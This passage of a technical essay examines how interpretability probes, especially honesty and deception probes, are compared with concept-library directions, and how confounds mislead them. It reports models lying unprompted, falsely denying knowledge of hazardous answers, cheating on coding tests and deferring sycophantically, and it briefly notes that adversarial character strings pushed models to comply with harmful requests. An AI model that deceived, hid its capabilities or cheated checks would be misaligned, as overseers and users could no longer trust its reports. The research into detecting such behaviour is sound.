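One reason is that activations tend to share a large common component. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between activations for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. A cosine that high would be extremely unlikely if directions were drawn uniformly at random. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found the effect substantial in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but much smaller in Llama-2. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the cosine into each coordinate's contribution and showed that a few coordinates are sometimes responsible for the high similarity.

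Researchers can detect a common component in activations by dividing the length of the average activation by the average length of the activations. A ratio near one means that a single shared direction dominates. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses this ratio alongside the cosines of random pairs. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) corrects for the common component by measuring the average cosine of random pairs at each layer and subtracting it.

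Taking the difference between two group means removes the common component, so the auditor's library largely avoids this problem. A second one remains. Even after subtracting the mean, activations vary much more along some directions than along others. If $S$ is their covariance matrix, the cosine between two random vectors with that covariance has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}}{\mathrm{tr}(S)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}},\qquad d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}$$

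where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ acts as an effective number of dimensions. If the variance is the same in every direction, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}=d$. Suppose instead that 40 of the 4,096 dimensions carry half of the variance and the other 4,056 share the rest equally. Then $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is only about 158 and the standard deviation is 0.08, five times the uniform value. A single pre-chosen name now needs a cosine of about 0.16 to pass the 5 per cent test, and the best of 16,384 random names typically reaches about 0.3.

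A difference-in-means vector could match a named direction well even if they had no concept in common. If the auditor split her replies into two groups at random, the difference between the group means would mostly lie along the directions in which activations vary most, as many of the library's directions do.

The appropriate null also depends on the probe. Ridge regression gives less weight to high-variance directions, so with random labels, plenty of data and a small penalty, its weight vector lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary. In the example above, its cosines with random difference-in-means names would have a standard deviation of about 0.011, slightly less than the uniform value. The auditor can estimate the null without a formula by shuffling her labels, repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and the search for the best name, and recording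 the result. A thousand repeats give a null that accounts for her model, her probe and the overlaps between the names.

Shuffling the labels tests only whether they matter. A more demanding comparison uses probes for real but unrelated distinctions, such as whether the code is in Python or Java. If those probes also match "honesty" at 0.3, then the auditor's probe matching it at 0.3 is weak evidence that the probe has found honesty.

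### When the right name is missing

A match can be far above every chance level and still have the wrong name. Suppose the auditor's replies differ mainly in whether the chatbot defers to the user. Let $u_D$ and $u_H$ be the named directions for deference and honesty, each of length one, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The learned direction is

$$\hat w = 0.6\,u_D+0.8\,e$$

where $e$ is a direction of length one that is perpendicular to both. Its cosine with deference is 0.6. Its cosine with honesty is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, entirely because honesty overlaps with deference.

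If the library contains both names, regression without a penalty finds the weights that reproduce both cosines:

$$\beta_D+0.6\,\beta_H=0.6,\qquad 0.6\,\beta_D+\beta_H=0.36$$

The solution is $\beta_D=0.6$ and $\beta_H=0$. Once deference is in the description, honesty adds nothing.

If the library doesn't include deference, regression on honesty alone gives honesty a weight of 0.36, the same as its cosine with the learned direction. That is 23 standard deviations from zero under the uniform null, and above the value of about 0.3 from the example with uneven variance. The significance test gives the correct result, because the learned direction is related to the honesty direction. But this doesn't show that the relation is specific to honesty, which is only the best match among the names available.

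The auditor would not notice the error from the part that the regression leaves unexplained either, because a large remainder is normal. Learned directions contain noise and quirks of the texts they were learned from, so even deference, the correct name, leaves 64 per cent of the squared length unexplained, compared with 87 per cent for honesty alone. She can guard against the error by listing rival explanations before she looks at the matches and adding to the library any that it lacks.

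Having every relevant name would not settle the matter completely, because different sets of names can describe the same directions. Replace honesty and deference with their sum and their difference:

$$u_+=\frac{u_H+u_D}{\|u_H+u_D\|},\qquad u_-=\frac{u_D-u_H}{\|u_D-u_H\|}$$

One might call the first direction "courtesy", since it combines honesty with deference, and the second "flattery", since it is deference without honesty. They are perpendicular and span the same plane as the originals. The learned direction has cosines of 0.54 with courtesy and 0.27 with flattery, and their squares add up to 0.36, the same share of squared length that deference captured. Both sets of names rebuild the same vector, but the auditor would report that her probe had found deference and no honesty if she used the original names, and a mixture of courtesy and some flattery if she used the new ones.

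Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that one can mix a dictionary's entries and adjust their coefficients to compensate without changing the reconstruction. A penalty on each coefficient, like the one in an SAE, removes most of this freedom and leaves only the order and signs of the entries undetermined. There is therefore a reason to prefer an SAE's directions over mixtures of them, because the SAE's directions describe many activations with few active entries. A concept library lacks this justification because people chose its entries, for example by including "honesty" but not "courtesy".

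### Reading and writing directions

So far the comparison has assumed that each concept has one direction. In fact, the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction along which the concept changes the activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the two. Suppose an activation is a sum of writing directions $a_j$, each multiplied by the strength $z_j$ of its concept. A linear probe with reading direction $b_i$ then gives the score

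$$b_i^\top h=\sum_j z_j\,b_i^\top a_j$$

For the probe to measure concept $i$ accurately, $b_i^\top a_i$ must be close to 1 and $b_i^\top a_j$ must be close to 0 for every other concept $j$, but $b_i$ need not be parallel to $a_i$.

Take honesty and deference again, with a cosine of 0.6 between their writing directions, and use two coordinates for the plane they span:

$$a_D=(1,\,0),\quad a_H=(0.6,\,0.8),\qquad b_D=(1,\,-0.75),\quad b_H=(0,\,1.25)$$

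The reading direction for honesty gives 1 for honesty and 0 for deference, and the one for deference does the reverse. Both are perfect probes, yet each has a cosine of only 0.8 with its own concept's writing direction. The cosine between the two reading directions is −0.6, while the cosine between the two writing directions is +0.6. An auditor would therefore conclude that honesty and deference are opposed if they compared only probes, but related if they compared only difference-in-means vectors.

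The gap can be much larger. In their Proposition 9, Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular directions $c_i$, one per concept, and two further directions $a^*$ and $b^*$, nearly perpendicular to the rest and to each other. They define

$$a_i=c_i+\lambda a^*,\qquad b_i=c_i+\lambda b^*$$

All the writing directions share $a^*$ and all the reading directions share $b^*$. Since $a^*$ and $b^*$ are almost perpendicular, the shared parts hardly affect the scores, and with enough dimensions the probes can be as accurate as one likes. But with $\lambda=3$, the reading and writing directions of the same concept have a cosine of about 0.1, while the writing directions of any two unrelated concepts have a cosine of about 0.9. An auditor who judged matches by cosine would therefore miss the first pair and wrongly match the second.

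Their Proposition 11 describes when this cannot happen. If no reading or writing vector is longer than $\gamma$ and every probe's error is below $\epsilon$, then

$$\cos(a_i,b_i)\ge\frac{1-\epsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the error approaches 0, the two directions converge, and the directions of different concepts become perpendicular. With concept strengths scaled from −1 to 1, the extreme example requires vectors of length $\sqrt{10}$, which makes $1/\gamma^2$ equal to 0.1. The propositions show what is possible in an idealised linear model, but they do not establish how large the gap is in any real model.

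Ridge and logistic regression fit a reading direction, while a difference-in-means vector estimates a writing direction if the two groups of texts differ only in the concept. The auditor's logistic probe is therefore a different kind of direction from the library's difference-in-means vectors, and she could make a fairer comparison by computing a difference-in-means vector from her own replies. Garg and colleagues note that an SAE's encoder holds reading directions and its decoder holds writing directions. When a researcher trains a probe on SAE features and maps its weights back through the decoder, the result is a sum of writing directions, which need not resemble the direction that best reads the concept from the activations.

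### The choice of inner product

The cosine also depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to give a number, because that rule determines lengths and angles. The ordinary inner product, $w^\top u$, weights all coordinates equally.

In the earlier example of candour and reply length, the difference-in-means vector was $(1,1)$ and the ridge direction was proportional to $(1,\tfrac14)$, giving a cosine of 0.86. Doubling the unit for the length coordinate halves its values, so the difference-in-means vector becomes $(1,\tfrac12)$. The probe's weight on length must double to keep every score the same, so the ridge direction also becomes $(1,\tfrac12)$. The cosine is now 1, although the underlying data and the probe's predictions have not changed.

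Yao and colleagues state the general rule that if an invertible matrix $A$ transforms the activations, a difference between activations changes from $v$ to $Av$, while a probe must change from $w$ to $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same scores. Software hides this distinction by storing both as lists of $d$ numbers. Rotations and uniform rescaling preserve the cosine between $v$ and $w$, but other transformations generally do not. The problem is worse inside an attention head, where one can transform the vectors that the head compares so that their cosines change but the model's output does not. Those cosines are therefore not properties of what the model computes. The same transformation has no effect on the residual stream, where the auditor works.

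Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked whether training determines a correct inner product. They studied the last step of a language model, which gives the next token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for the text and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the cosines between vectors. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of cosines to the other.

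Park and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary each without the other, as with the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman. A causal inner product makes the directions of all such pairs perpendicular. Under some assumptions, they derived a version that anyone can calculate from the vocabulary:

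$$\langle \gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma'$$

Using this inner product is equivalent to "whitening" the token vectors (rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction) and then taking ordinary cosines. Multiplying by the matrix that defines it, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, also turns a concept's reading direction into its writing direction. Requiring perpendicularity leaves one free number for each dimension. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principle for setting these numbers, so they used the simplest choice. In tests of 27 concepts on Llama-2, most pairs were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, and related concepts, such as pairs of languages, formed visible clusters.

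Such an inner product would change the auditor's result. Honesty and deference are probably causally separable, since a chatbot can be both honest and deferential, or neither. If the inner product makes them perpendicular and keeps $e$ perpendicular to both, honesty's match with the learned direction falls from 0.36 to 0, even if the library has no entry for deference.

However, near-zero cosines after whitening are weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated analyses from this line of work and found that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular, even joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. The same happened with nonsense categories containing items such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with an untrained unembedding matrix. When a vocabulary has no more tokens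 than the space has dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever they mean. Real vocabularies are larger, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

Park and colleagues also did not cover the intermediate layers, where auditors usually work. The closest equivalent there is to whiten the activations, which makes $S$ the identity matrix and brings the standard deviation of a random cosine back to 1/64. But a covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 400 replies, so the auditor would need activations from a large collection of other texts. Whitening also magnifies directions in which activations hardly vary, including any that contain mostly noise. She could calculate the ranking with and without whitening and report whether "honesty" comes first in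 each.

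## Does the probe reveal the model or its own training data?

The auditor's probe direction depends on her training data as well as on the model. A flexible probe can memorise its examples, and even a linear probe will use whatever separates the two groups of texts, whether or not that is honesty. Either problem would also affect any match she finds.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe takes the vector that ELMo, a 2018 language model, computes for a word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

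The control task assigns each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, with common tags more likely, and gives every occurrence of the word that tag. If "bank" is assigned "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. A second probe of the same kind then learns to predict the random tags from the same vectors. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed on new sentences only by memorising each word's tag during training. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

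| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on real tags. But the network with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorising each word's usual tag, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

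To copy this design, the auditor needs to assign random labels to something that recurs in the test set, as words do in new sentences. Her individual replies don't recur, so if she labelled those at random, any probe would score about 50 per cent. If her 400 replies came from 40 programming exercises, with ten replies to each, she could give each exercise a random label. A probe that predicted these labels on new replies would be recognising the exercises. It could predict candour in the same way if the chatbot hid its errors more often in some exercises than in others.

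### Counting the effort

Selectivity varies with the size of the probe, so Hewitt and Liang had to search for settings that gave both high accuracy and high selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes how much effort the probe needs to learn its task. This is one way to define ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues left undefined.

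Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the "online" version of the method, she sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

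$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probe that becomes accurate after a few examples gives a short code.

Suppose the auditor sends her 400 labels in blocks of 40, 40, 80 and 240. The first block takes 40 bits. If the average then falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 bits per label as the training set grows, the total is $40+24+32+48=144$ bits, compared with 400 without a probe. If the averages were instead 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the total would be 260 bits, even if a probe trained on all 400 replies ended up just as accurate. A second version of the method, which also sends the probe's weights and counts their bits in the total, gave similar results.

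Voita and Titov applied this to the tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's first layer. Accuracy was 97.5 per cent on real tags and 91.9 per cent on random ones, but the online code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the random ones.

Accuracy on random labels depends on the model as well as the probe, although both methods treat it as a test of the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed this by running the same probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's accuracy on random labels fell from 49 per cent on GPT-2 to 36 per cent on the copy, and a neural network probe's fell from 70 to 46. This is probably because a probe must recognise a word to memorise its label, and some activations make that easier than others. Voita and Titov's results fit this explanation, since the code for random labels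 grew from 302 kilobits at ELMo's input layer to 717 at its second layer.

The choice of control can therefore change which probe looks best. Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains a prefix to make GPT-2 output the tag itself. It had the lowest selectivity of their three methods, but it learned the least on its own, judged by its accuracy on the randomly initialised model. It predicted only 13 per cent of real tags correctly there, about as many as always guessing the most common tag, while the two ordinary probes predicted 39 and 48 per cent.

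### What surface features already predict

Even a probe that has not memorised its training data can succeed by tracking something other than the intended concept. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) gives an example from research on detecting whether particular texts were in a model's training data. Some benchmarks compare texts from before the model's training cutoff with later ones. These differ in topic and style, so a classifier can tell them apart without access to the model, and a probe's success is not evidence that the model remembers any of them. Braun therefore compares the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences, rather than with chance.

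In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots conflicting instructions. For example, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) might ask for JSON, a data format, while the user asked for plain prose. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of the input to predict which instruction the reply would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes) of 0.97. The baseline, which used shuffled labels, had an accuracy of about 0.50.

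But a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side had asked for which format reached 0.80, because the model followed the system prompt much more often in some types of conflict than in others. The activations therefore added 17 points rather than 47. Even 17 may be too high, because the classifier adds up a separate contribution from each feature. It cannot express a rule that depends on two features together, such as "the reply will be in JSON, whichever side asks for it".

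The probe that reached 0.97 multiplied the difference in means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix, which gives nearly the same direction as ridge regression with a small penalty. Logistic regression peaked at 0.92, and the plain difference in means peaked at 0.81, only 0.01 above the surface baseline. The three directions were far from parallel. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine between the difference in means and its covariance-corrected version was 0.022, compared with an average of 0.012 for two random directions in that space. Logistic regression had a cosine of 0.069 with the difference in means and 0.296 with the corrected version.

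An auditor could get three different lists of best-matching names from these data. The fairest comparison with a library of difference-in-means vectors would use the direction that barely outperformed surface features.

Baselines are also subject to error. In Braun's tests on real models, the correction for surface differences varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much between random splits of the data as the null distribution did. Allowing for this raised the study's one nominally significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion about the models. If the auditor's text classifier scores 0.80 on 100 held-out replies, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a probe score of 0.83 would be little evidence that the probe does better.

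### Instructed lies

For honesty probes, the most obvious unwanted cue is the instruction to lie, because researchers often collect lies by asking for them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one of their 2025 deception probes with such instructions. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the training texts were true scientific facts, each of which appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. A logistic probe learned to distinguish the two cases using every token of the fact except the last five. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception data in much the same way.

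Since the facts are identical in both groups, a probe can't predict the label from their wording, but it can predict it perfectly from the instruction. Hiding the instruction's tokens from the probe does not fix this, because attention can carry information from the instruction to every later token. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how instructions affect the internal features of two small models that judged statements true or false, in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* Average SAE feature values were similar under truthful and neutral instructions but shifted substantially under a deceptive one, most in the early and middle layers. A probe could detect that shift without detecting whether any particular answer is a lie.

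Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest reply. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always ranks honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the instruction-trained probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on falsehoods the model told while playing a character, such as a flat-earther. The probe scored 0.862 when only the false replies followed a role-play prompt and 0.438 when the true replies followed the same prompt.

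They then tested whether the probes confuse truth with obedience. The model is asked for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The instruction-trained probe scored 0.170, so it usually ranked the false but obedient reply as more honest. A second probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on stories in which a character has a reason to deceive, scored 0.393. Every other earlier probe also scored below chance, except one whose ranking was often reversed on the other tests.

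To fix this, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions whose system prompt demands the wrong answer. They supplied both answers and labelled each by its truth, so obeying the prompt no longer coincided with being honest. Their probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test, as expected, since they designed the training data to break that link. Its score of 0.976 on role-played falsehoods with a shared prompt is better evidence, although they expect that other confounds remain.

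More data would not necessarily have helped. The probe trained on the largest dataset in their comparison, with 129,776 responses, scored 0.032 on the formatting test. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a larger collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games and lies told under pressure. Such variety helps with a confound only if some of the sources contain the concept without the confounding feature, or the feature without the concept.

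Probes trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell can miss lies it tells unprompted. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), one detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but caught fewer than one in ten unprompted lies, though the unprompted lies were subtle.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined a harder case from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies that four open models produced. In this case, a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although tests have shown that it does. The benchmark's instruction-trained probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

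A good ranking would not have proved much here either, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowing the answer. Checking whether a reply contains such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." (78 lies and 112 honest replies). Directions built from honest and deceptive role-play at Llama's middle layer separated these lies from the honest replies no better than random directions can.

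They then built a direction while holding the reply constant. They asked 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, wrote the same denials after both sets, and took the difference in mean activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. The control was imperfect because a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent in a later set with matched questions.

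### Holding out whole conditions

Testing the probe on an ordinary test set does not expose such cues, because the test set contains them too. Suppose half of the auditor's replies concern Python and half concern Java, and the chatbot hides an error in 80 per cent of the Python replies and 20 per cent of the Java replies. A probe that recognises only the programming language would be right about 80 per cent of the time on a random sample of new replies. If the auditor trained the probe only on Python replies and tested it only on Java replies, the programming language could not help it tell the test replies apart, because it would be the same in all of them.

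*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, reports an example of this test. The researcher gave Gemma-2-2B coding tests that it could pass only by cheating, under 17 conditions that varied the scenario and how the model was steered. Probes trained to predict cheating scored about 0.85 within conditions but near chance on any condition left out of training. The researcher concludes that the probes had learned features specific to each condition. The model could also have encoded cheating along a different direction in each condition, which would produce similar results, so they do not show that it lacked the information. The evidence is also weak because it comes from one small model, the two language models that judged the replies agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating, and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written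 work.

### The history of truth probes

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns truth. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark argued that language models have a truth direction. Their linear probes separated true from false in several sets of simple statements, such as those about the locations of cities and translations from Spanish, and a direction found on one set also worked on others. But in Levinstein and Herrmann's negation tests, described earlier, probes that had looked accurate dropped to around chance once statements contained "not".

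*Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, explained the failure with two directions. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Then, roughly,

$$h \approx \mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of that topic and form. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

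A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements finds a direction proportional to $t_G+t_P$. For negated statements, the step from false to true is $2(t_G-t_P)$. The probe therefore scores true negated statements above false ones by

$$2\,(t_G+t_P)^\top(t_G-t_P)=2\big(\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2\big)$$

The probe still works if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and classifies true statements as false if $t_P$ is longer. When they are equally long, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are also perpendicular, so someone comparing those directions by cosine similarity would conclude that they were unrelated.

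Training a probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted such a direction on Qwen3-32B, and it perfectly separated true from false statements when affirmative and negated statements were considered separately.

Later work suggests that the original failure does not always occur. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that it depends more on the language model than on the probe. It also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on affirmative facts were nearly perfect on that kind of fact from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they generalised well only from the middle layers onwards. Accuracy on affirmative facts therefore could not have shown which layer to use. On the two-direction account, the polarity-sensitive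 direction $t_P$ is longer than the general truth direction $t_G$ in the early layers and shorter later.

Correcting for negation did not remove the other confounds. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt truth probes using both affirmative and negated statements in the training data, with one version using plain statements and the other adapted to chat. On the formatting test, the plain version scored 0.070 and the chat version scored 0.105.

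### Separating honesty from deference

The auditor's own data contain a confound. The code is always faulty, and she chose users who hope to hear that it works, so a reply is honest exactly when it contradicts what the user hopes to hear. A probe for deference with its sign reversed would therefore fit her labels perfectly. Her direction could match "honesty" because, as described earlier, honesty overlaps with a concept the library doesn't name.

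*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows how a direction from uncrossed data can mislead. Buchan steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a difference-in-means vector that pointed from agreeing with a user towards disagreeing. To tell deference from settled opinion, Buchan presented the model with both sides of each question, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. Steering cut agreement by 89 per cent on topics where the model had agreed with both sides. But it also cut agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 per cent, so the direction was not specific to deference.

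Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, crossed the two factors, whether the user is right and whether the model agrees. If the model knows the answer, honesty and agreement come apart:

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Honest | Dishonest |
| Model disagrees | Dishonest | Honest |

Let $\mu_{RA}$ be the mean activation when the user is right and the model agrees, $\mu_{WD}$ the mean when the user is wrong and the model disagrees, and so on. The auditor can then compute separate directions for honesty and deference:

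$$v_H=\tfrac12(\mu_{RA}+\mu_{WD})-\tfrac12(\mu_{WA}+\mu_{RD}),\qquad v_D=\tfrac12(\mu_{RA}+\mu_{WA})-\tfrac12(\mu_{RD}+\mu_{WD})$$

Her original replies cover only the right-hand column of the table. Their difference in means, $\mu_{WD}-\mu_{WA}$, exactly equals $v_H-v_D$. She had therefore been measuring honesty minus deference, and the relative size of each depended on the model.

The auditor also needs conversations about sound code, because if the code is always faulty, the honest replies are always the ones that call it broken. The state of the code, the user's opinion and the chatbot's verdict can combine in eight ways, which allows 50 of her 400 replies for each combination. She also needs to exclude cases in which the chatbot is simply mistaken. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly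 both before and after the options swap places. To check for mistakes, the auditor could ask the chatbot about the same code in a fresh conversation with a neutral user.

Some combinations will be rare. For example, a chatbot that recognizes that a user's code is sound will seldom tell the user, who is already satisfied, that the code is broken. The auditor could write such replies herself, but Al Zami and colleagues cite evidence that probes do worse when trained on text the model did not produce.

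What a probe detects also depends on the layer. For simple facts and arithmetic, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed one direction for agreeing with a user who is wrong and another for agreeing with a user who is right. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so a sycophancy probe there would mostly have detected agreement, whether the user was right or wrong. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty more broadly.

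With the crossed data, the auditor can compare $v_H$ and $v_D$ with the library separately. If her first match came from honesty, $v_H$ should match "honesty" at least as well as her original direction did, and $v_D$ should not match it. If $v_D$ matches too, the stories behind the library's "honesty" direction may also have mixed honesty with deference.

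## Does the match depend on how the concept library was written?

Like the auditor's probe, each named direction in her library comes from a set of texts, so quirks of those texts could also affect a match. The best evidence that this need not be a serious problem comes from Scherbakov and colleagues, who used about two million synthetic stories to build the 1,036-entry library described earlier. They computed its directions in six models (the base and chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and tested them on held-out texts.

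### How well the directions transfer

In one test, they left out all the stories in one language, in one genre or by one of the two story-writing models. They computed each direction from the remaining stories and used it to classify the ones left out. They also computed a direction from the left-out stories alone and measured the cosine between the two directions. The table gives the range of medians across three models.

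| Left out | AUROC on the left-out stories | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One story-writing model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

The classification is almost perfect in every case, but these stories are easy to classify. When Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the activations with weighted counts of words and two-word phrases in the English stories, the median AUROC was still 0.986. Word counts did worse on a few pairs, including truthfulness and lying (0.834).

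One entry in the library contrasts admitting an error with hiding it, the same distinction the auditor draws. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of its 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one, so her earlier worry that a match might come from apologies in both sets of texts applies to this library. Scherbakov and colleagues tested how much such words matter by replacing the 60 most distinctive words of a pair with neutral nouns and recomputing the direction. In eight of ten pairs, the new direction had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old one, and the lowest cosine among the ten was 0.78. However, none of the ten pairs concerned truthfulness or admitting errors, and the test does not remove apologies that use other words.

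The directions could also be used to find examples of their concepts in text that wasn't written to illustrate them. The researchers scored 128,000 real chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages by the cosine between each token's activation and each direction. For each pole of each pair, they kept the 128 highest-scoring texts and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judge whether the marked phrases expressed that pole. About half of the texts contained a phrase that clearly did, and every pair had at least one confirmed example in every model family. But gpt-oss-120b judged each phrase only against that pair and its description, so a phrase that scored highly because of a neighbouring concept could also pass. The researchers note that apologies often scored highly on the direction for admitting errors.

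They steered each model along 1,035 of the directions while it answered neutral prompts on the pair's theme. The judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best layer and steering strength, the combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27, depending on the model.

Another steering experiment used a stricter control, random directions of the same length. The researchers appended strings of near-meaningless characters to harmful requests, which made the models more likely to comply. They then pushed the activations back along the five library directions that the strings had shifted most, one at a time. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 for the random directions. In Gemma, where the strings had worked poorly, the score fell only from 0.101 to 0.091. At least in some models, then, steering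 along these directions has a larger effect than steering along random ones.

### How many stories a direction needs

A direction computed from only eight stories per pole classified new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93. But two directions computed from separate sets of eight stories had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per pole, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

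A simple model of sampling noise fits these figures. Suppose each computed direction is the stable direction plus independent noise, and the noise's squared length shrinks in proportion to the number of stories $N$. Two such directions then have a cosine of about

$$\frac{1}{1+k/N}$$

With $k=11$, this gives a cosine of 0.42 for 8 stories and 0.92 for 128. Each eight-story direction would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.42}\approx 0.65$ with the stable direction, so it can classify reasonably well even though it is less similar to a direction from another eight stories. If the auditor's replies vary as much as the stories do, her difference-in-means vector from 200 replies of each kind would have a cosine of about 0.95 with one from a fresh sample.

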